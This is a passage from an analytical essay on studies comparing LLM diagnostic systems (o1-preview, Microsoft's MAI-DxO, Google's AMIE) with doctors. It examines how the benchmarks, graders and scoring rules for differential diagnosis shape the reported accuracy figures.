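It does not measure restraint in ordering tests, however. allenlimd points to a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, for whom o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and four specialist consultations. The tests included a bone marrow biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample from inside the bone with a needle, though the model suggested it only if there was reason to suspect leukaemia. The graders called the plan helpful, but the scale gave them no way to mark down a plan for being too long. A hospital that followed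 all of it would have spent a great deal of money and put the patient through weeks of tests. The 1.5% figure therefore does not show how often the model would over-test.

### Written reasoning and treatment

The second experiment used 20 NEJM Healer cases, each divided into four stages, for a total of 80 answers. The researchers graded the answers with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. It gives points for a clear summary of the patient's problem and for a ranked differential with reasons for and against each entry. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of its 80 answers. GPT-4 had done so on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80, and residents (doctors still in specialist training) on 16 of 72.

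These gaps are large, and the two graders agreed on nearly every score, but they were grading the write-up. A doctor who has the right diagnosis in mind but leaves out the reasons against the alternatives loses points, and a well-argued wrong answer can score well. The figures for GPT-4 and the doctors come from a study at Beth Israel Deaconess and another hospital. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors on reasoning but was also "just plain wrong" significantly more often, according to Beth Israel Deaconess's own account, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024). Brodeur and colleagues also checked whether o1-preview's first lists for the Healer cases included the cannot-miss diagnoses, and found no significant advantage over any comparison group.

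In *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) took the reasoning scores as a sign that the model may set out its logic more consistently than "human clinicians under stress". But the doctors were working through virtual patients for a study, so their scores reflect how much they bothered to write down more than how they think in a crisis.

The third experiment tested management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient. It used five vignettes based on real cases, with questions about topics such as antibiotics and end-of-life care, and a marking scheme from a panel of 25 experts. o1-preview's median score was 89%. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors had a median score of 34% with conventional resources such as internet searches and reference works, and 41% when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

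The 55-point gap between o1-preview and unaided doctors is the largest in the study, and allenlimd considers it the most misleading. The marking scheme works mostly like a checklist. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, is worth 19 points spread over 22 items, with no deduction for unnecessary tests. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who names only the three most useful steps will score badly, while a model that writes several pages will pick up most of the points.

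This is a strong objection to the size of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. GPT-4 also writes at length, was graded on the same checklist and scored less than half as high as o1-preview. Some of the improvement must come from the content of o1-preview's answers, unless they were very much longer than GPT-4's. The small sample is a bigger problem, because o1-preview answered each case once and its 89% is the median of only five answers.

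### Unpublished cases and probabilities

The six unpublished cases come from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The test-taker has to propose three diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, choose one and suggest the next steps. o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4, 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The doctors' scores come from a trial with 50 generalists.

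None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for o1-preview's lead over the doctors without GPT-4 runs from just below zero to 41 points, so the true lead could be very large or zero. Its interval against GPT-4 runs from 19 points behind to 28 points ahead, so this experiment gives no real evidence that o1-preview improved on its predecessor.

The fifth experiment has had the least attention and the most mixed result. Earlier researchers had asked 553 practitioners, mostly doctors, to estimate, before a test and after a positive or negative result, how likely a patient was to have a disease. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview each of the same questions 100 times. The table shows the median estimates after a positive test, next to the range the medical literature supports.

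| Condition | Range in the literature | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart) | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

On the ischaemia question, o1-preview raised its estimate by about the right amount after a positive stress test. The effect of a test result is usually measured by converting probabilities to odds (the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that they don't) and seeing how much the result multiplies them. According to the literature, a positive stress test raises the probability from 1–4.4% to 2–11%, which multiplies the odds by between 2 and 3. The practitioners' median estimate went from 10% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 21. GPT-4's went from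 2.5% to 69%, a factor of more than 80, and o1-preview's went from 5% to 11%, a factor of 2.3.

On urinary infections, o1-preview did worse than the doctors. Its probability estimate rose from 15% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by about 50. The practitioners' medians imply a factor of 16, and even the high end of the literature implies only 9. All three groups badly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. The model gave excellent estimates on two questions but shared the profession's errors on the others, so it had not learned to weigh evidence proportionately in general. This fits the script concordance results described earlier, in which reasoning models also overweighted a single new fact.

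### From "superhuman" to "eclipsed most benchmarks"

The preprint had "superhuman performance" in its title and claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but its results did not support this. The lead o1-preview had on the unpublished cases was not significant, there was no clear advantage on cannot-miss diagnoses, and doctors came closer than the model on one probability question. The preprint also had 79 emergency patients instead of 76 and slightly different scores, but the overall pattern was the same.

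The title of the journal version drops the word "superhuman", and the paper concludes that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". The authors acknowledge in it that the improvement was not robust for cannot-miss diagnoses or the unpublished cases. The claim about benchmarks is much easier to defend than "superhuman", because a benchmark is a particular test with a particular marking scheme, and o1-preview did beat the available doctors' scores on several of them by wide margins. It is also narrower than the claim in many headlines that AI diagnoses better than doctors.

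The authors' main caution is that every experiment used only text. Manrai told Harvard Magazine that doctors also have to listen to the patient and read X-rays and ECGs. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) quotes Rodman as saying that LLMs are good at putting together information "that a physician curates from other sources". This applies even to the emergency records, which the researchers didn't edit, because the nurses and doctors who wrote them had already decided what to ask, measure and record.

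The study covered only internal and emergency medicine, not surgery or most other specialties. It also tested the model by itself, although doctors would most likely use it as an adviser and might ignore good advice or accept bad advice. For these reasons the authors want prospective trials, in which researchers would give some clinicians the AI and follow what happens to their patients. "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians," Brodeur told the digital health publication DHI. Manrai said the same and added that some companies would probably use the results to suggest otherwise.

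Outside experts were mostly impressed. David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai, told Michigan Public that the technology was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", although he thought the outcomes of ordinary medicine were subtler than a tricky final diagnosis. Reich and Nadkarni, who work for the same hospital group, commented on the two April studies within weeks of each other and came away with very different impressions of what LLMs can do. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that these systems were starting to look like useful second-opinion tools, especially for avoiding missed diagnoses. The emergency results give his view some support, though the results on cannot-miss diagnoses don't.

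Arya Rao, the MGB study's lead author, was more sceptical. Smithsonian magazine reported her saying that the sequential thought these models produce is "not at all the same thing as how we teach medical students to reason". She may well be right, but her objection is to calling the process reasoning, and it doesn't explain why o1 found the diagnosis for more emergency patients than two trained doctors did.

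Rodman has two uses in mind. One is a second opinion on request, which many doctors already get informally from LLMs. The other is software that reads hospital records in the background and warns the team when a diagnosis seems to be going wrong, as it might have done for the patient with lupus. He told Narang in June that his group had "largely moved on" to this kind of research. Such a system would run on thousands of patients a day, most of whom already have the right diagnosis. Its value would therefore depend heavily on how often it raised false alarms, which none of the six experiments measured.

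## The view that purpose-built diagnostic systems outdo doctors

Rao and colleagues tested chatbots much as a member of the public would use them. Microsoft and Google have built software for diagnosis, and both report that it beats primary care doctors, even when it starts with very little information and has to gather the rest itself. If they are right, the failures in the MGB study may come from using off-the-shelf models, and good engineering may be able to fix them.

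Microsoft's evidence comes from simulated cases. Google has tested its system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), on published cases, on actors playing patients and, in 2025, on real patients at a Boston clinic.

### How Microsoft's benchmark works

Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark because they thought the usual benchmarks could hide faults such as ordering tests indiscriminately. They used 304 consecutive clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases from 2017 to 2025, so they could not pick the ones that suited their system.

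One of the short openings describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his scans, and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The test-taker can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a specific test, or end the case by giving a diagnosis.

The Gatekeeper, which answers these requests, is OpenAI's o4-mini. It has access to the final diagnosis and follows rules that doctors wrote. It may give only what the question or test would have produced in real life, so it reports a scan's findings without interpreting them. It also refuses vague requests, so a test-taker has to order a blood count, for example, rather than "blood work."

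In early trials, test-takers often asked for information that the published case did not include, and the Gatekeeper replied that it was not available. That reply was a clue, because it meant the patient's real doctors had not looked for that information. The Gatekeeper now generates invented results for these requests and presents them in the same way as real ones.

Another LLM, the Judge, compares the test-taker's diagnosis with the published one. The Judge is OpenAI's o3, and it follows a rubric that doctors wrote:

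| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The same disease, or a more specific version of it |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change |
| 3 | The right general category, but with a major error that would change the tests or the outlook |
| 2 | Largely wrong, with only superficial similarities |
| 1 | Completely wrong, and likely to lead to harmful care |

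A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. For the man with chest pain, "disease of the aorta" would probably get a 3 and fail.

All the questions asked before the next test are billed as one $300 visit. Software matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price in a large US health system's 2023 list. This works for over 98% of tests, and an LLM estimates the price of the rest. Nori and colleagues accept that prices vary a lot between hospitals, but the same price list applies to every test-taker, so comparing their costs is reasonably fair.

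The Judge and the best-performing versions of Microsoft's system both ran on o3, so the Judge might have graded answers that resembled its own more leniently. To check this, Microsoft's in-house doctors regraded 56 of the system's answers and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict. Such leniency therefore can't explain much of the result.

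### How MAI-DxO decides what to do next

MAI-DxO's panel of five simulated doctors debates the case in rounds. One, Dr. Challenger, argues against the leading diagnosis, and another, Dr. Stewardship, vetoes expensive tests that would add little. In each round the panel can ask up to five questions or order up to three tests, and it gives a diagnosis once its confidence passes a threshold. The software then prompts the panel to confirm the diagnosis, and the panel can keep investigating if it isn't sure.

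Hospitals could run the system with or without a budget. With one, the panel is given the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them. Without one, it can order any tests, up to three per round. In the most expensive version, the ensemble, several panels work on the same case separately and another panel picks the best of their answers. The computing for a single panel costs about 15 cents a case, far less than a scan.

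### One case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues published the full transcript of one case, about a 63-year-old woman who was breathless and swollen. They ran the case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, so o3 could not have seen it in training. It was the most recent case available, so they are less likely to have chosen it because the run went well.

The opening included doctors' findings of thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels, in the middle of her chest and behind her abdominal organs, which is much more than a triage nurse would know.

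The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds. It first asked about her symptoms, medicines and past operations, and learned that she had been getting more breathless for two months, slept on three pillows and was unusually thirsty. She was taking desmopressin, a hormone that reduces urine output. In the next round, the panel looked for signs of autoimmune disease and found few. It then asked why she was taking desmopressin and whether she had had any scans. The Gatekeeper replied that specialists had diagnosed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes the body lose too much water. It also gave the findings of an MRI and two CT scans, which showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

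At this point the panel ranked IgG4-related disease first, an immune disorder in which tissues swell and scar. Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, came second, and lymphoma third. Dr. Challenger pointed out that signs of disease in the bones would favour Erdheim-Chester, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 would be quicker and cheaper. The test came back normal, and Erdheim-Chester moved to first place.

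The panel ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the thigh and shin bones, and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All the results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. The panel correctly diagnosed the disease and repeated its diagnosis when asked whether it was sure.

The panel followed good diagnostic practice by keeping the less likely disease on its list, doing a cheap test first and revising its diagnosis when the result came in. Rao and colleagues describe LLMs as settling too early on one answer, which the system didn't do in this case.

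The transcript also reveals a weakness in the benchmark. It marks which of the Gatekeeper's replies came from the real case, and 12 of the 21 were invented. These included the normal IgG4 result that changed the panel's assessment, the biopsy's appearance under the microscope, and X-rays showing the disease's typical pattern. The Gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis and instructions to stay consistent with the case, so its textbook findings aren't surprising. Real tests are often less helpful. For instance, a biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and an X-ray can be hard to read.

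The physicians who checked the Gatekeeper's replies for leaks would probably not have flagged an invented result for being too tidy, because such a result can still be entirely appropriate. In this case the effect on accuracy is probably small, because the BRAF mutation was real and strongly supported the diagnosis. The human doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper, so the invented results probably raise accuracy for any doctor or AI that thinks of the right test, and are a poor guide to which would do better with real results.

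The billing also has a loophole. The panel asked the patient about earlier scans instead of ordering new ones, so it got the findings of two CTs and an MRI but was charged only for the conversation. A real doctor can also save money by asking for old scans, but few patients could repeat a radiologist's report from memory.

### The result: up to 85.5% against 20%

For comparison, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper through a chat window and were not allowed to look anything up. They gave 764 diagnoses in all, averaging about 12 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case.

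| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's two main claims are that its system is far more accurate than doctors and that it costs less. Both are true, but the highest accuracy and the lowest cost come from different versions. Diagnosis by the ensemble that scored 85.5% cost more than twice as much as diagnosis by the doctors. The version with a budget cost about a fifth less than the doctors and was still right in four cases out of five. That seems the more impressive result, since the ensemble's extra six points of accuracy added nearly $4,800 per patient.

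The table also compares results on different sets of cases. MAI-DxO attempted all 304, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's team didn't look at those 56 until it had finished designing the system, to avoid tuning the software to them. On those cases, the version without a budget got 47 of 56 right, or 83.9%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere between about 72% and 91%, but the best of the 21 doctors got 41%, so chance can't explain the gap.

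Memorisation can't explain it either, because accuracy did not fall on the newer cases. This argument holds even though Nori and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they call these cases "provably outside the training corpora". They write elsewhere that only the majority were published after the models' training data ended.

A score of 20% doesn't mean that these doctors would fail 80% of patients in their own clinics, because a family doctor would refer most of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues make this point and ask whether such a system is more fairly compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

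The more serious gap in the evidence is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The benchmark would not penalize a system that suspected a rare disease in everybody, although such a system would do a lot of harm in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

The benchmark also scores only the final answer. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) criticises this use of the journal's cases, because naming the right disease is only part of the expert's job at a CPC. The paper introduces CaBot, a system that presents a case as an expert would.

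This limits how far Microsoft's result counts against the MGB study. Starting from a short opening, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis much more often than the doctors did. But Dr. Hypothesis tracks only three conditions at a time, and Rao and colleagues gave no credit for an incomplete list. MAI-DxO might well have failed many of their differential questions and still solved the cases. It is also unclear how much the panel contributed, since o3 did nearly as well without it.

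### Peer review and the move to hospitals

In 2025, Microsoft announced MAI-DxO in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presenting it as a step towards that goal. The work had not yet passed peer review. *Science* published it on 22 October 2026, six months after the study by Brodeur and colleagues.

The published version addresses some of the earlier objections. In *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) puts MAI-DxO's accuracy on the 304 cases at 83%, compared with 22% for doctors without reference material and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches. The doctors did better when they could look things up, but they still scored less than half as high as the system.

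The researchers also added a set of US emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes these as common emergency visits from a research database called MIMIC-IV-ED. The result suggests that a system that does well on medical puzzles can also do well on ordinary illness, which had been unclear. MAI-DxO's lead was 33 points on the emergency cases, compared with 47 points on the journal's cases over doctors who had references, as you would expect if part of its advantage on the journal's cases came from knowing about obscure diseases.

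The new results came from newer models. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best, and improvements in the underlying models account for much of the system's progress. The comparison still included no specialists.

Peer review means independent experts found the methods sound enough to publish, but a peer-reviewed simulation is still not a clinical trial. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) had a headline about "real doctors", but its summary said the test took place under controlled simulation conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* said more directly that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

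Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, in the emergency department and on the wards. 박 reported in October that the study had begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned. It has no published results, so nobody yet knows whether MAI-DxO helps patients.

### Google's AMIE on published cases and actors

Google took a different approach with AMIE, designing it to talk to patients, but its first major comparison with doctors involved no conversation. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in Nature, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave the model 302 CPC cases and asked for ten possible diagnoses for each. The list included the right diagnosis in 59% of cases, compared with 34% for unaided clinicians. Nori and colleagues point out that the model received each case as a ready-made summary and did not have to gather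 any facts.

Google's next studies also tested how well information was gathered from patients. They used a medical school exam format in which trained actors play patients and examiners mark the student's consultation. In the early versions, both AMIE and the doctors talked to the actors by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies as showing that AMIE was comparable to primary care doctors and in some respects better.

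Text chat gave the AI an advantage, though. An LLM works in text, whereas few doctors consult by typing and most rely on seeing or at least hearing the patient. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, another Google paper, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) concede that the earlier studies may have underestimated the doctors for this reason, and they repeated the comparison by video.

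The video version of AMIE divides the work among three LLM agents. The Talker speaks to the patient and has to reply quickly, so it processes only the last five seconds of video. The Planner works more slowly in the background, keeping a differential diagnosis and a list of things to find out, such as exactly how a chest pain began and where it spread. The Perception agent processes a longer stretch of video and records signs that the Talker might miss. If the patient coughs at the start of the call, the other agents can still use that observation ten minutes later. In automated tests, AMIE took an average of 2.6 seconds to reply, down from 21 seconds in an earlier design.

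Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios. Ten US primary care doctors, with an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency, handled the same scenarios as AMIE by video. They kept their cameras off because AMIE had no visual appearance. Twenty other primary care doctors then assessed the consultations.

AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of scenarios, and the doctors did so in 77%. When the correct diagnosis could be anywhere in the top three, the scores were 98% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. So when the doctors' first choice was wrong, they had usually still listed the right condition second or third. Both AMIE and the doctors filled in a form with their diagnoses after each call, but AMIE had the help of extra computing time to write several drafts and combine them.

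AMIE averaged 83% and the doctors 68% on a 20-point checklist drawn up for each scenario. The widest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the doctors 47%. Nagda and colleagues explain that the doctors tended to rely on questions, probably because they normally examine people in person. AMIE would talk the actor through a physical test step by step, without making the calls longer.

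It is doubtful whether all this examining led to better diagnoses. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was about the same when the study tested it by text chat, where it could not see the patient. A thorough examiner will score well on a checklist that gives points for each manoeuvre, whether or not the manoeuvres matter, and the checklist that allenlimd criticised in the Science study has much the same problem. Nagda and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how often such examinations are necessary.

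AMIE was also inconsistent at recognising visual signs. In separate automated tests it recognised behaviour that shows pain 88% of the time, but tremors only 24% of the time and nystagmus (a flickering of the eyes that can indicate a problem in the brain or inner ear) only 3%. During one consultation the actor moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE failed to detect the error. Such a mistake would be easy to correct in a clinic but could be serious if no doctor was watching.

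The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition. They leaned towards the doctors for rapport, but the difference wasn't significant. Some of the scenarios involved complaints that had already cleared up, so the study is a better test of restraint than Microsoft's 304 cases. But actors follow a script, know what is wrong with them, give consistent answers and aren't frightened.

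Nagda and colleagues also cite randomised, blinded studies in specialist medicine. In one, cardiologists made fewer clinically significant errors on complex cases when they had an AI's help. In another, an AI's plans for treating breast cancer were comparable to those of oncology fellows (doctors training in the specialty). These doctors are a stronger comparison group than generalists, but neither study reports that an AI working alone beat specialists.

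### AMIE with real patients

AMIE is the only one of these systems with published results from real patients. Brodeur and Rodman, who also worked on the Science study, worked with Google to test it at a large Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and told them what the problem might be. Their doctor then received a transcript and a summary.

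A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, or if AMIE seemed likely to cause harm. No physician had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE had told a patient that a past operation was still to come. This is encouraging, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of those that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would be many patients in a busy clinic.

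Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors read the patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who had completed both steps. It was in the top three for 73 of them and first for 55.

These are strong results for a system that had only a typed conversation to work with and could not examine anyone or order a test. They are hard to reconcile with the MGB study's account of LLMs as helpless at the start of a case, although the grading here was far more lenient. A list earned credit if it contained the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, in any of seven places, and irrelevant entries did not lower the score.

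The 90% figure has two other weaknesses. Two of the study's authors graded AMIE's lists, knowing they were AMIE's. One of the two, Rodman, lists Google Research among his affiliations. More importantly, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Their diagnosis was usually the opinion of a doctor who had been sent AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. If a doctor read that a cough was probably bronchitis and wrote "bronchitis" in the record, AMIE would be marked correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, though many of them may have had easier problems. It was still high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so AMIE's influence on doctors can't account for most of the result.

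The study gives no matching accuracy figure for the doctors. Instead, evaluators compared AMIE's lists and plans with the doctors' without being told which were which. The researchers cut both lists to the same length for each patient, because AMIE's were usually longer and their length would have shown which were AMIE's. This also removed the advantage of listing more conditions. The evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

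This draw could count for or against AMIE. The doctors saw the patients, could examine them and knew the practice's routines, so matching them was a good result for AMIE. But most of the doctors who answered the survey had read AMIE's transcript, and 57% of those readers thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study therefore came closer to comparing AMIE with doctors who had its help than with doctors working alone. A trial that gave only half the doctors the transcript would have allowed both comparisons.

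The doctors' advantage in practicality and cost deserves more attention. The Microsoft benchmark suggests that an AI can diagnose more cheaply than doctors when it has built-in cost control, but in an actual clinic, AMIE proposed plans that doctors considered less economical. AMIE had no equivalent of Dr. Stewardship, and it may have lacked information about what the clinic could easily do.

The patients were also a fairly easy group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so someone like the man with chest pain would probably have been sent to hospital rather than to AMIE. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English as their main language, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

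Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues also tracked how AMIE's diagnoses changed during each conversation. It often had an accurate list early on, which again counts against the idea that LLMs can't diagnose early in a case. But its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, so a doctor reading the transcripts could not have used AMIE's growing confidence to identify the ten patients whose diagnosis it had missed.

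## What counts as a correct differential diagnosis

In the Boston clinic, AMIE got credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on its seven-place list. The chatbots in the MGB study got full credit only if they chose every condition on the answer key and nothing else. AI Nexus Daily's *Can AI Chatbots Reason Like Doctors?*, reposted from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives the example of a model that names six of seven possible diagnoses. A grader could reasonably give that answer 86%, but Rao's team would count it as a failure.

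### One list under four rules

Suppose the man with chest pain is a test case, and the answer key lists seven conditions: heart attack, aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism, pericarditis, acid reflux, a strained muscle and a spasm of the oesophagus. A model lists all of them except pericarditis and ranks aortic dissection first.

With partial credit, the model gets six out of seven, or 86%. Under the MGB study's strict rule, it fails because pericarditis is missing. Graders using the Bond score, the 0-to-5 scale in the Science study, look only for the condition the patient turned out to have. That condition, dissection, is on the list, so the answer gets a 5. Microsoft's Judge scores a single final answer, so the model also gets a 5 if its final answer is dissection.

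The table gives the results for this answer and four others, all invented. The last column assumes the model gives the first condition on its list as its final diagnosis.

| Model's answer | Share of the key named | MGB strict rule | Bond score | Microsoft's Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven, without pericarditis; dissection first | 86% | Fail | 5 | 5 |
| Six of the seven, without dissection; heart attack first | 86% | Fail | Probably 0 | 1 |
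| Dissection and nothing else | 14% | Fail | 5 | 5 |
| All seven plus a collapsed lung; dissection first | 100% | Fail | 5 | 5 |
| All seven and nothing else; heart attack first | 100% | Pass | 5 | 1 |

The list without dissection is the dangerous one, because a doctor who relied on it might never order the scan. Under partial credit and the strict rule, it scores the same as the list without pericarditis. The two lists score differently under the Bond score and the Judge, but those methods also give top marks to a model that names dissection and considers nothing else, which is premature closure that happened to reach the right answer. The 1 in the bottom row slightly misrepresents Microsoft's test, where the model could have ordered the scan before giving a diagnosis.

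Brodeur and colleagues limited both doctors and models to five conditions per list in the emergency cases, so neither could have named every condition on a seven-condition answer key.

The rules also differ in what they compare a list with. In their 2023 study of ChatGPT, Rao and colleagues write that the MSD Manual's differential questions ask which conditions "cannot be eliminated" based on the history and examination. The answer key therefore records what experts thought a doctor should consider at that point, whereas the Bond score compares the list with the diagnosis eventually made. If the man's pain had turned out to be shingles, with the rash appearing two days later, a list without shingles might have matched the experts' key perfectly and still received a Bond score of 0.

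Scoring in hindsight has the advantage of not depending on one group of experts' opinion about which conditions belong on the list. But it can reward a list that has little to do with the patient. A fixed list of five common causes of chest pain would score a 5 for many patients, even if nobody had read their notes. Capping the length of the list limits this padding but doesn't prevent it.

The same set of answers can support a sceptical or an enthusiastic headline, depending on what counts as correct. For the 143 journal cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first on 52% of its lists, while 98% of the lists included the right diagnosis or something close to it.

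### How an answer can be 75% right and still fail

The models in the MGB study were about 75% accurate on differentials, yet they also failed more than 80% of them. The 75% figure comes from the Peter Attia MD commentary and is consistent with the paper's numbers. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, so a typical model scored about 86%. In the regression, accuracy on differentials was 8 points lower than on diagnostic testing, while accuracy on the other three question types was 5, 8 and 13 points higher than on testing. If all five types counted equally, a typical model's accuracy would be about 82% on testing, 74% on differentials and 95% on final diagnosis.

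Both figures can be true because, under an all-or-nothing rule, one wrong choice fails the whole question. Suppose every differential question has six choices, and a model gets each one right with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. The probability of getting all six right is 0.75⁶, or about 0.18, so the model would fail about 82% of the questions while getting three-quarters of the choices right. The real questions vary in length, so this is only an illustration.

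| Choices the model gets right | Failure rate with one choice | Failure rate with six choices |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 75% | 25% | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 96% | 4% | 22% |

Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misreads a case will probably get several choices wrong at once, which would concentrate the errors in fewer answers and lower the failure rate. A model with 75% accuracy could have any failure rate from 25% to 100%. It would fail 25% of the time if it got a quarter of its answers completely wrong and the rest completely right, and every time if it made one or two mistakes in each answer.

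Together, the two published figures imply that the average failed differential was still more than two-thirds right, whether or not the errors were independent. If 20% of the answers were fully correct, the other 80% must have averaged about 69% to bring the overall figure to 75%. If fewer were fully correct, the failures must have averaged more, up to 75%. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* lists premature closure among the study's findings, but a model that named one condition out of six or seven would usually score far below 69%.

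The strict rule also makes progress hard to see. Accuracy has risen from about 60% to about 75% since 2023, but with six independent choices, that would only lower the failure rate from 95% to 82%. Someone who looked only at failure rates could easily conclude, as Succi did, that there had been little improvement.

A score of 75% with partial credit is less impressive than it sounds. In 2023, Rao and colleagues scored every option in a question as a separate decision, so ChatGPT earned points for leaving out wrong options as well as for choosing right ones. Random guessing would get about 50% on that scale. The newer study seems to have scored answers in much the same way. Its weaker models got only about 60% of final diagnoses fully right but scored around 85% with partial credit. That gap is hard to explain for questions with one right answer unless the models also earned points for rejecting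 wrong ones.

If so, 75% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The list without pericarditis would score higher than 86% on this scale. For example, if the question also offered three wrong options and the model avoided them all, it would get nine of ten decisions right and score 90%.

### The 90% and 80% figures

Mass General Brigham's press release almost certainly mixed two scales when it contrasted over 90% success on final diagnosis with over 80% failure on differentials. It made the 90% claim for all 21 models, but under the strict rule, failure rates on final diagnosis ran up to nearly 40%. The best models do reach 90% under that rule, since Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* puts their failure rate at 9%.

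Under the strict rule for both tasks, the models still do much worse on differentials than on final diagnoses. They failed differential questions more than 80% of the time, and some models failed every one in certain groups of cases. But the rule itself causes some of this gap. A final-diagnosis question normally has one right answer, so recognising the disease is enough, whereas a model can recognise the disease and still fail a differential question by getting any of the other conditions wrong.

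The table of failure rates shows roughly how much this matters. A model that gets 90% of its choices right would fail 10% of questions with one choice and 47% of questions with six, a gap of 37 points even though it is equally good at both tasks. If its accuracy on the longer questions then drops to 75%, its failure rate rises by another 35 points, to 82%. In this example, about half of the total 72-point gap comes from the number of choices and half from the model's weaker performance.

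Even with partial credit, which doesn't penalize long questions in this way, the models scored about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnosis. That gap is the fairer measure of their weakness, and it is far less dramatic than the contrast between 90% and 80%.

### Does one missing condition matter that much?

The best defence of the strict rule is that patients can die of the one condition a doctor leaves out. A differential that is 86% right doesn't help a man with chest pain if it omits dissection and that is what he has. Extra conditions may also deserve a penalty, as Succi argues in the Medical Economics interview, because doctors may spend time and money ruling them out.

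The Peter Attia MD commentary adds that a model that names the right disease 90% of the time may lack the broader list it needs to catch the other 10%. This is a good reason to grade the whole list instead of just the top answer, but it doesn't justify requiring a perfect list. A grader could instead check whether the true diagnosis appears further down the list in cases where the model's first choice was wrong.

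The strict rule treats all omissions alike, so a model fails whether it leaves out a strained muscle or a torn aorta. An 80% failure rate could mean that chatbots regularly overlook fatal conditions, which would make them unsafe for a hospital to use, or that they tend to skip minor ones, in which case a hospital might still reasonably use them.

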